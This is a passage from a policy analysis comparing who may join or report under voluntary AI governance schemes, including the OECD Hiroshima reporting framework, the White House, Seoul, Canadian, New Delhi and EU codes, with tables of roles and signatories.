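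Of the 24 organisations that reported in the first round, eight wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and ten mixed the two or took another approach. So a quarter of the reports under a code for developers came from organisations that presented themselves mainly as users of AI, well before the OECD announced it was extending the framework to them. The title of the OECD's September analysis still calls all 24 "AI developers". An earlier OECD article, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, describes the participants more precisely, as mostly "developers or deployers", with some smaller advisory or research institutions.

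The organisations also differed in what they described. Thirteen reported on company-wide practice, ten combined that with material on specific models, and one concentrated on models. This makes the reports hard to compare, because under the same heading one may describe a company-wide testing policy and another may describe how engineers tested a particular model.

A report's length was a poor guide to the organisation's importance. In their study's appendix, Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's report at ten pages and Microsoft's at 60. They found that some makers of foundation models relied on links to documents already published, or were vague about how their policies work in practice. They suggest that companies under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail when the format is loose, even though they could give more. Smaller developers tended to write at length about testing but say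 little about who in the organisation was responsible.

### Three participants outside the usual mould

Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in April 2025. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has one author, who writes in the first person about a governance framework he has designed for schools. The framework includes checks before a school adopts an AI tool, a method for testing educational AI and a plan for labelling AI-generated teaching material. The author states that the framework is "pre-deployment" and has not yet involved collecting any data, and that he does not train foundation models.

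On that evidence, the school was reporting neither as a developer nor as a deployer. It had written a framework for how schools should govern AI and was looking for partners to try it out. Bogen and colleagues complain that many organisations failed to separate what they do from what they plan, but the school's author repeatedly identifies his plans as plans. The study's size classes can mislead here, because Fayston counts as medium-sized based on the school's staff, though one person wrote the framework.

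Data Privacy and AI, the German consultancy, filed the shortest report of the round. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) came out on the same day as the school's. The question on data quality and bias was about what the organisation itself does, but the answer in the OECD's published copy begins "I recommend to my clients". The consultant could only describe advice, which clients might not follow, so the report gives one adviser's view of good practice and no information about any actual AI system.

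TELUS Digital is a large Canadian IT services and data annotation company. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) marks three questions "not applicable" on the ground that the company "does not deploy Advanced AI systems". These questions concern sharing information about incidents, telling users that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content. The report also treats questions about privacy policies and training data as not applicable to the company's deployment of AI. At 43 pages, it is still the second longest of the 24 reports, and much of it describes general information security.

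In its answer about marking content, TELUS Digital adds that its own product, Fuel iX, is "clearly labelled as an AI system". Under the definition that Bogen and colleagues attribute to the OECD, Fuel iX would be an advanced AI system and the three questions would have applied. TELUS Digital evidently understood the word as most people would. Its report also hedges in ways that are strange for a company describing itself. One answer begins by saying that TELUS Digital "appears to have a comprehensive approach" to risks, which a Secretariat that checks only for completeness would have no reason to query.

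The OECD published all three reports. A stricter test of role would have excluded the school and the consultancy, and a stricter test of capability might have excluded TELUS Digital, by its own account.

### What participants told researchers in Tokyo

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) approached the first 19 organisations to report and interviewed staff who had written the reports at 11 of them. They held the interviews online in April and May 2025, for 30 to 45 minutes each. In June they discussed the results with most of the interviewees, Japanese officials and academics at the University of Tokyo.

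Staff at some companies that both make and use AI did not know which role to answer in. Others were unsure whether to describe particular models or company policy. Many found the purpose of some questions unclear. But some interviewees saw an advantage in the broad meaning of "advanced AI systems", because it let them report on smaller language models, models whose weights anyone can download, and AI agents without waiting for someone to revise the framework.

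Some companies wrote their reports for governments or international bodies, others for business customers, and others for the general public. Many also valued the exercise because it forced departments to talk to each other. When the researchers presented a sample ranking of the reports at the June meeting, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple scores could put companies off a voluntary scheme, and proposed that each report state its intended audience at the start.

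The sample leans heavily towards large companies. All 11 interviewees came from Japanese or American firms, among them Google, OpenAI, NEC and SoftBank. The researchers could not interview eight organisations, including Fayston, Data Privacy and AI, and the two other micro-enterprises, in some cases because nobody replied. The findings therefore show how large technology firms coped with an ambiguous form, but not why a school or a consultant wanted to fill it in.

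Bogen and colleagues heard that organisations in a narrow part of the market often cannot answer questions about data or risk controls because a supplier or client holds the information. Some specialised firms that might have benefited from the framework did not see where they fitted. They thought it was mainly for makers of foundation models, which was a reasonable conclusion given the code's title.

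### Version 2.0 and its three roles

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. In its press release, the OECD (2026) said the revisions extended the framework "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers". The revisions were also meant to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized firms.

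The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* now begins with a compulsory question about the organisation's role. An organisation can tick one or more of three roles, or choose "Other" and explain. Symbols on each of the 31 numbered questions show which roles the OECD recommends it for.

| Role | What the organisation does | Questions recommended | Questions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
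| Model developer | Designs, builds and trains AI models | 30 | How users learn that they are dealing with AI |
| Application developer | Builds applications or services on AI models and supplies them to deployers | 30 | Sources of training data |
| Deployer | Uses AI applications in real-world settings, usually with day-to-day control | 22 | Nine, including training data, secure testing, intellectual property and safety research |

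"Deployer" here means much the same as in EU law. In the earlier example of the housing-benefit tool, the laboratory would tick the first box, the software firm the second and the city the third. The university that tests the tool would probably have to choose "Other".

The new form addresses several complaints from the first round. Staff who were unsure which role to answer in can now declare it. Deployers can skip the stages of the AI lifecycle that do not concern them, and in the cybersecurity questions they can tick a box to say that a contract makes the model or infrastructure provider responsible. The OECD invites organisations to set thresholds for severe risk using whichever approach suits their role. A laboratory might set a limit on what a model can do, while a deployer might set one on how serious or irreversible a harm could be. Tick-boxes have replaced many of the open questions,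 which makes it easier to count how many organisations follow a given practice.

A company that selects two roles gives a single set of answers, so a reader may not be able to tell whether it follows a practice as a developer or as a deployer. Bogen and colleagues recommended separate guidance for advisory and research organisations, which now share the "Other" category with everyone else who fits none of the three roles. They also suggested letting readers filter reports by type and size of organisation, but the OECD's list has filters for keyword, country and reporting period.

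Some of the recommendations also fit poorly with what each role can do. The OECD recommends that deployers answer the question about publishing reports on a system's capabilities and limitations, a task the code gives to developers. It does not recommend that they answer the question about exchanging incident reports with others, although deployers are often the first to notice a problem. They may answer it anyway, since every recommendation allows for others "where relevant".

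### Who pledged and who filed in 2026

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch. The list that the OECD (2026) published the next day is much more varied than the 2025 list. It includes RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando, the French public research body CEA, which works on nuclear and other energy, and dozens of small French AI firms. The laboratories known for large models that pledged include OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere. Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

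Pledging to report did not reliably predict who would. Anthropic and the Japanese companies NTT and Hitachi filed reports without having pledged. Of the organisations on the list, only about 20 had a version 2.0 report online by the end of November. These included RATP but not CEA, Zalando, Amazon or Mistral AI. Those four may still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time, and the cut-off for its next full analysis is 15 January 2027. In 2025, by contrast, all 13 companies named in advance had reported within nine months.

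Meta and xAI have not reported in either year. Meta's absence is more surprising, since Ema and colleagues list it among the 17 organisations that helped to shape version 1. The framework now covers a transport operator and a school but lacks two of the companies whose models the G7 presumably had in mind. Because the scheme is voluntary, widening eligibility does not make those companies report.

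According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026. The OECD published them together on 2 October.

| Country | 2025 reports | Version 2.0 reports, June to September 2026 | Version 2.0 reports, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| United States | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 | 0 |
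| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** | **4** |

The most obvious change is that organisations based in France have started reporting. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch. Japan, which led the Hiroshima process in 2023, supplied the most reports in the first round. Two rounds are too few to prove a pattern, but national governments' enthusiasm appears to affect who reports at least as much as the definitions do. No organisation based in Italy or the United Kingdom, both G7 members, has reported in either year.

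Sixteen of the 31 organisations had also reported in 2025. By Bogen and colleagues' size classes, 12 of these are large, one is medium-sized (Fayston) and two are micro-enterprises (Data Privacy and AI, and the Romanian firm MGOIT). The sixteenth, Infosys, is also a large company but reported too late for their study. The 15 newcomers include RATP, the advertising company Criteo, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research service Jus Mundi.

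Only a handful of the 31 organisations, chiefly Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, are widely known for building leading general-purpose models. Several of the others also train their own models, so the rest can't all be counted as deployers. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 "build or deploy" AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), a figure that illustrates how much the two roles now overlap. Some have a few internal research agents, and others put agents into thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents. Eight described assessments that also cover the tools, data and other systems the model can reach, which an organisation using someone else's model is well placed to assess.

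The four reports from November came from small or little-known organisations: Odysai in France, Cognisant in Japan, SUHUL in the United States and By My Side Labs in South Korea. None of them had been on the list of pledges.

### A wider form for the same code

The OECD has widened its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* to include "developers, deployers, and providers of advanced AI systems", who can use it to show their alignment with the code's eleven actions. The G7 has not changed the code, and its title still refers only to organisations "developing" such systems. A deployer can answer all 22 questions recommended to it and still have reported on only part of the code.

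Some of the OECD's material also still reflects the older scope. In December 2026 the menu of its AI website described the framework as one for "organisations developing advanced AI systems". The old wording also appears in the questionnaire, where one question recommended to deployers, but not to model developers, is how users can tell that they are interacting with an advanced AI system "developed by your organization".

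The OECD's practice settles who may report but leaves open whether a deployer endorses the code by reporting. Under version 1, an organisation had to both commit to the code and complete a questionnaire to join the brand, so the OECD treated committing and reporting as separate acts.

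## How do other voluntary commitments choose whom they cover?

The US government obtained written promises from AI companies in July 2023, three months before the G7 finished the Hiroshima code. Canada published a code that September, and other governments and an industry body followed. Some of these texts apply only to the most powerful models, while others divide organisations by role and set different tasks for those that build AI and those that run it.

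### The White House commitments

The first seven companies to make voluntary commitments to the White House were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien found it notable that the commitments explicitly targeted "frontier" models, meaning those at the leading edge of capability.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and guarding unreleased weights. It names no companies and has no procedure for joining. It refers to those making the commitments only as "companies", which will engage with academia and civil society "as appropriate".

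A separate clause limits any commitment that mentions particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. A model had to be more powerful than these to be covered, so the clause left out everything the companies were selling on the day they signed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, made this point within days and added that narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth also seemed to be excluded.

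Most of the ambiguity comes from the word "current". If it means July 2023, the threshold is fixed, and by late 2026 many models have passed it, including some that nobody would call frontier models today. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a new model is covered only if it beats every earlier one, so a company whose model comes second need not test it under the commitments. The named examples suggest a fixed date, but the drafters did not state one. They also did not explain how to compare a model that is better at programming with one that is better at everything else.

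The scope clause affects five of the eight commitments: testing, securing model weights, rewarding people who find flaws, marking AI-generated content, and reporting publicly. The other three concern sharing information, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change. A company could do most of what these three require without training a frontier model.

This became relevant in September 2023, when eight more companies joined. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site on AI, lists them as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Several were better known for other parts of the value chain: Nvidia for chips, Scale AI for preparing training data, and Palantir for data-analysis software. Adobe and Stability made image generators, which could fall within the scope if they were more powerful than DALL-E 2 and its rivals. But Palantir's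 promise to test new models "within scope" covers little unless Palantir trains a model more powerful than the frontier. The White House had chosen prominent AI companies, but how much each one had promised depended on whether its models met the capability clause.

The companies intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text gives no end date, and the only official copy is now in the archive of the Biden White House. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers some of the same issues. It places duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether one state's law counts as the "regulations" the companies had in mind, so a company could argue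 in good faith either that its promises continue or that they have lapsed.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

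The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) use "AI" to mean only frontier AI, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

The word "match" avoids one weakness of the White House clause by covering companies whose models equal the leader's, as well as leading models already on sale. The threshold still moves, so a model can drop out of scope when competitors overtake it. The signatories also reaffirmed a list of eight existing good practices, which correspond one for one to the White House commitments. Companies that signed both texts have therefore made similar promises twice, each time for a different set of models.

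The Seoul text covers organisations that "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems". "Deploy" is used here as engineers use it, to mean releasing a model, and "their" excludes a hospital that only uses someone else's model. Governments, civil society, academics and the public are outsiders under the text, and signatories have to explain how, "if at all", they involve such groups in assessing risks.

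An organisation can sign wherever it is based, but the location of its headquarters affects which government it deals with afterwards. The text defines a signatory's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Where appropriate, signatories are supposed to take advice from their home governments on risk thresholds and to share with them, or with other trusted parties, details that are too sensitive to publish.

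Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine had already made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, calls all 16 "AI tech companies", a loose description of the Technology Innovation Institute, which is a research institute funded by the government of Abu Dhabi.

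Some of the 16 signatories probably had no model that met the definition. Schwab and colleagues write that developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable models, and six of the signatories are based elsewhere (Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute). Based on estimated computing power, they also place Mistral AI and Cohere below California's 10²⁶ threshold as of July 2026. This evidence is indirect, because computing power is a rough guide to capability and California's threshold is newer than the Seoul text. Still, few people in May 2024 would have considered the best models from Samsung or IBM as capable as GPT-4.

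A company without a frontier model can sensibly sign, because its promises will apply if it ever trains one, and until then it has told the public what it would do. But 16 signatures don't mean that 16 organisations had models to which the commitments applied.

The two host governments "secured" the signatures, according to the British announcement, and published no way for organisations to apply. Officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page for the text. The page records no later changes.

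### Canada's developers and managers

Canada's code, which its industry ministry published in September 2023, divides responsibility more explicitly than either of these texts. It applies to organisations "developing" advanced generative AI systems or "managing the operations" of them. A manager in this sense is close to a deployer, because it runs a system and monitors its behaviour, whether or not it built the system.

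The code's capability test is about breadth of use. *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), explains that the code covers generative systems that people can adapt to many uses, including some the systems weren't trained for. It gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples and excludes tools for specific, low-risk jobs such as correcting grammar. The test doesn't compare systems with the best models, so a system stays in scope when a better one appears.

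ISED (2023) sets out 18 measures in the code and specifies who should take each. Some measures apply to all advanced generative systems, and others only to those available for public use.

| Who takes the measure | For all advanced generative systems | Added when the public can use the system |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | Reduce risks of harm; guide downstream users; check training data; test for bias; keep a database of incidents; test performance widely; test against attacks; compare with recognised benchmarks; assess cybersecurity | Use several lines of defence, including outside audits; publish capabilities and limits; offer a free way to detect generated content; describe the training data |
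| Managers only | Identify systems that people could mistake for humans; monitor for harm | None |
| Both | Have a risk management framework; share information; assess possible harms | Managers also assess cybersecurity |

Making a system public raises the number of measures developers are responsible for from 12 to 16, and the number for managers from five to six. Developers therefore take on most of the additional measures, even when the manager decided to make the system public.

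The division of duties works well for incidents because each party does what it is in a position to do. If a chatbot gives wrong health advice, the manager is expected to notice, adjust its own safeguards if it can, and tell the developer if it can't. The developer then records the report and updates the system. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul one has a similar provision.

The division is less convincing elsewhere. None of the fairness measures applies to managers, although a manager decides what the system is used for and on whom. Suppose a bank adapts a general-purpose chatbot to answer questions from loan applicants. The developer could test the model for bias and still miss a problem that arises only with the bank's instructions and customers. Under the code, the bank would have to assess possible harms in general, but would not specifically have to test for bias. If the bank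 ran a chatbot only for its own staff, the cybersecurity measure would not apply to it as a manager, even if the chatbot could read highly confidential files.

In March 2025 the ministry published a guide to help managers, which the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026) summarises. The guide covers matters such as checks before buying a system, security and human oversight, under the five of the code's six principles that apply to managers (all except fairness).

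### Who signed in Canada

The ministry's news release, the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023), described the code as commitments that "industry can sign". The code itself uses the broader word "organizations", and the list of signatories follows the code. At least nine of its 46 names are not ordinary companies:

- Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute are research institutes, and between them they anchor Canada's national AI strategy.
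- The Council of Canadian Innovators is a trade association for technology firms.
- Alloprof, which helps pupils with homework, and CNIB, which supports blind people, are charities.
- The Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute is a non-profit that works on AI assurance, and MaRS Discovery District is a non-profit centre for start-ups.
- OACIQ regulates real-estate brokers in Quebec.

Most of these probably count as managers, if they fit either role. A homework charity, for example, may well run a chatbot for pupils. It is harder to see which systems a trade association would develop or manage, apart from office tools, and it may have signed more to support the code than to carry out the measures. The published list doesn't show whether a signatory joined as a developer, a manager or both, so readers cannot tell which of the 18 measures it has accepted.

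The companies are just as mixed. Cohere trains large language models, while Mastercard, Interac and the bank CIBC are mainly users of AI. TELUS Digital also signed, although it told the OECD in its Hiroshima report that it "does not deploy Advanced AI systems". The code does not require a Canadian headquarters, so foreign companies such as Lenovo and SAP's Canadian arm could also sign. It does ask signatories to support "inclusive and sustainable growth in Canada".

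OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta made the four systems that the ministry uses to illustrate the Canadian code's scope, but none of them has signed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta had accepted the White House commitments two months before the code came out, so they were willing to make similar voluntary promises. Many organisations that use AI have signed the code, but few of the companies whose systems it was written about have done so.

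The ministry's list has also stopped growing. Six organisations joined 40 others in March 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), and the list still has 46. The government intended the code, which remains in place, as a bridge to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill then before Parliament. AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* records that the bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

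### Guides that nobody signs

Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business* apply to three roles. Developers build AI systems, providers build those systems into products and services, and business users use those products and services in their work. "Provider" is therefore a narrower term than in the EU, where it includes a company that trains a model and sells it under its own name. The Japanese guidelines would class that company as a developer. In the housing-benefit example, the laboratory would be the developer, the software firm the provider (and probably also a developer, because it adapts the model) and the city the business user.

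An organisation works out which of the three roles it has and reads the parts of the guidelines that apply, along with the principles common to all three. It does not sign up to the guidelines. They cover all AI, not just advanced systems. The government revises them regularly, most recently in 2026.

Japan's AI guidelines give business users a prominent place, which is unusual among these texts. They also address developers and providers directly, so they support shared responsibility better than they support giving deployers final authority. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, reads Japan's AI policy as addressed to "those who use AI in business contexts". Wang, who works for a private company, argues that the organisation deploying AI should have the final say over what the AI does, and so has an interest in finding governments that agree.

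The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) took a similar approach in its February 2024 *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, but with two main roles instead of three. A developer designs or builds an AI system, and a deployer puts one to use, whether its own staff or another firm built it. The software firm in the example would be a developer and the city a deployer. The original guide covers "traditional" AI, meaning systems that classify or predict, and a 2025 supplement covers generative AI. The guide is for organisations in the region and also has recommendations for governments. As in Japan, organisations can follow it without signing anything.

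Neither guide needs an eligibility rule, because organisations don't have to be admitted to use it. A university or charity that runs an AI system can apply the advice for deployers. The drawback is that there is no list of organisations that follow either guide, so outsiders can't hold a particular organisation to a promise.

### China's industry alliance

China's AI Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government, published safety commitments in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed at the start, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. Zhipu had also signed the Seoul commitments.

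The companies promised, among other things, to set up risk management teams, test models before release and protect data and computing infrastructure. These are mostly tasks for an organisation that trains models. Several signatories also run large consumer services on the models they train, so they are deployers in one sense, but they signed as companies responsible for their own systems. A bank or hospital that only buys AI would have little to do under the commitments.

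Unlike a government, an industry body already has members, and it can ask them to sign without deciding in public which ones are at the frontier. Chinese law also affects what a signature adds, because binding rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the Chinese public whether or not their operators have made any voluntary commitment.

### The New Delhi commitments

India announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026, at the fourth summit in the series that included Seoul. The Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the participants as "leading frontier AI companies, along with India's own innovators", according to Digital Watch's machine-generated transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). He did not define "frontier" or explain how the government had chosen the participants.

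The Asia Group's *The big picture India’s AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, names 11 signatories. Seven are foreign: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Indian signatories are BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. The minister called 12 people to the stage, so the list may be missing one.

All 11 signatories develop models rather than only using them. But including the Indian signatories broadens the meaning of "frontier". Sarvam launched a language model with 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) at the summit, and Gnani launched one for recognising speech. Both models are designed for Indian languages and may handle them very well, but a speech-recognition model would not meet the Seoul definition of frontier AI because it does not perform a wide variety of tasks.

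This mattered less than it would have at Seoul because the promises don't depend on a model being dangerous or unusually powerful. Millennium Post's *Leading AI firms, innovators make ‘New Delhi AI Impact Pledge’* reports that participants will publish statistics on how people use their AI, drawn from anonymised data, by the next summit. They will also test their systems in a selection of languages and cultural settings, and choose for themselves which tools and systems to use. A small company with a good Hindi model can do both, and might do the testing better than a large American one.

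The capability test at Seoul identified models that might cause severe harm, whereas "frontier" in New Delhi served more to describe the companies India wanted to feature at the summit. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complaining that risks from child safety to loss of control "didn't make it to the official outcome".

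An airline that deploys a customer-service chatbot has usage data that could show how AI affects jobs, and it could test the chatbot in several languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) refers to the parties as "participating organisations", which would not exclude a deployer like this from joining. But *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the language commitment as one for "AI model providers", and the signatories fit that description.

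The commitments have not yet come due. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027. The Asia Group expects participants to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, which all the foreign signatories except Meta have already used.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Role | Type | Capability | Location | How an organisation joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
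| White House, 2023 | Mainly model developers | Companies | Above the "current industry frontier" | No condition | The White House obtains its commitment |
| Seoul, 2024 | Developers that release their own models | Organisations, nearly all companies | Level with the most advanced models or above | No condition; headquarters determines the "home government" | The host governments obtain its commitment |
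| New Delhi, 2026 | Model developers in practice | Mostly companies | "Frontier", with no definition announced | Foreign and Indian | The Indian government announces it as a participant |
| China's AI Industry Alliance, 2024 | Mainly developers | Companies | AI models generally | Chinese companies in practice | It signs through the alliance |
| Canada, 2023 | Developers and managers | Any organisation | General-purpose generative systems | No condition | It signs, and the ministry lists it |
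| Japan, current edition 2026 | Developers, providers and business users | Businesses and public institutions | Any AI, with more for advanced systems | Activity in Japan | No signature; it follows the guidance |
| ASEAN, 2024 | Developers and deployers | Any organisation | "Traditional" AI; generative AI in a supplement | Southeast Asia | No signature; it follows the guidance |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers | Any organisation | "The most advanced AI systems" | No condition | It states its support |

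Participation is mostly by invitation in texts that select by capability, and mostly open in those that select by role. This is probably because a government worried about the most powerful models already knows who makes them and can contact seven companies directly. There are too many chatbot operators to contact individually, so a text for deployers has to let organisations volunteer or do without signatures.

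Inviting signatories also removes much of the need for a definition. The White House did not need a precise account of "frontier" to decide whether Palantir could join, because officials could just ask the company. The definition matters later, when deciding which of a signatory's models the promises cover, and by then its vagueness favours the company. Invitation also disadvantages organisations that nobody asks. A university consortium that trained a leading model would have no published way to apply to the Seoul list, even though the word "organisations" would include it.

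Open codes have the opposite weakness of attracting only organisations that want to join. As far as its wording goes, any organisation that develops or manages a suitable system can sign Canada's code, and charities and research institutes have done so, but the makers of ChatGPT and Llama have not. Those companies seem to have been more willing to sign when a head of government invited them, with a ceremony and a short list of famous names, than when a ministry offered a code.

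Location is rarely a formal condition, but the lists clearly include the host's own companies. Naver and Samsung signed in Seoul, four Indian developers signed in New Delhi, and Canadian organisations dominate the Canadian code. Cohere is the only company on all four of the White House, Seoul, Canadian and New Delhi lists, although Schwab and colleagues place it below the frontier. A company's willingness to sign, and a base somewhere that a government wants represented, can evidently matter as much as the power of its models.

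Unlike the other capability-based texts, which are invitation-only, the Hiroshima code may be endorsed by organisations of every type. At Seoul, two governments could keep the membership roughly in line with the text's subject by choosing whom to approach. The G7 had no such filter, so whom its code covers depends on the wording, whereas the other capability-based texts largely left that decision to officials.

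## Who may sign the European Union's voluntary AI codes?

The European Union's two voluntary AI codes of practice are based on the AI Act, which defines the parties and gives them legal duties. An organisation has those duties whether or not it signs a code. By signing, it chooses how it will show the authorities that it complies. The definitions therefore matter more than they do in the Hiroshima code, which has no penalty for an organisation that misjudges whether it is "developing" advanced AI. Under the Act, an organisation that wrongly decides it isn't a provider could be fined.

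One of the codes covers general-purpose AI models, and only those who supply such models or may do so in future can sign it. The other covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content and has a separate section for deployers.

### Signing the code for general-purpose models

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission says any provider "or potential future provider" of a general-purpose AI model can sign. A senior executive completes a form and emails it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

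The words in brackets make eligibility slightly wider than the Act's definition of a provider. A company that has not yet released a model can sign, and the Commission sets no deadline for releasing one. A bank that only uses another company's model does not qualify unless it might later supply its own.

The European Commission's July 2025 invitation, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, described a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere". The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the practical effects of signing in more detail.

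| | Provider that signs and follows the code | Provider that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Apply in full | Apply in full |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By other adequate means, which it must report and explain to the AI Office, for instance by comparing them with the code's measures |
| What the Commission monitors | Mainly whether it keeps to the code | Whether its own measures satisfy the Act |
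| Requests for information and access to models | Probably fewer | Possibly more |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce a fine to reflect commitments the provider has carried out | No equivalent in the guidelines |

Following the code does not guarantee a provider protection from enforcement. EU law gives the stronger protection, a "presumption of conformity", only to organisations that follow harmonised technical standards. The Commission regards the code as a temporary tool until such standards exist.

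Whether a provider signs or refuses has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

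### Why one chapter concerns so few providers

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to duties that the Act places on all providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The safety and security chapter corresponds to extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. These duties include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft.

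The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That is 100 times the level above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

A provider whose model passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Commission will not accept that the provider's safeguards have removed the risk. It treats safeguards as part of what a provider must do once its model is in the class.

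A provider without such a model may still sign the safety chapter, but the Commission expects it to specify which of its models the measures will cover. The Seoul list does not show which models each signatory's commitments cover.

### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. A later version of the European Commission's list had 28 names, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. By August 2026, the list in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had shrunk to 21 names, again plus xAI.

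The 21 include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller companies that clearly train models, such as Aleph Alpha and the image-model maker Black Forest Labs. Fastweb is an Italian telecoms company, but it has trained an Italian language model. Outsiders will find it harder to tell which general-purpose model AI Studio Delta or Open Hippo supplies, if either supplies one yet.

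Eight little-known names disappeared between the two versions: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. AI Studio Delta was the only addition. The Commission gave no reason on the page. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have asked them whether they were providers.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This is a strange combination in terms of the code's structure, because a company with a systemic-risk model has all three sets of duties, but the rules allow a provider to opt out of chapters.

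Meta refused to sign at all. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If Kaplan is right about the measures, Meta has avoided some extra promises, but it still has the same legal duties and must explain its own way of meeting them.

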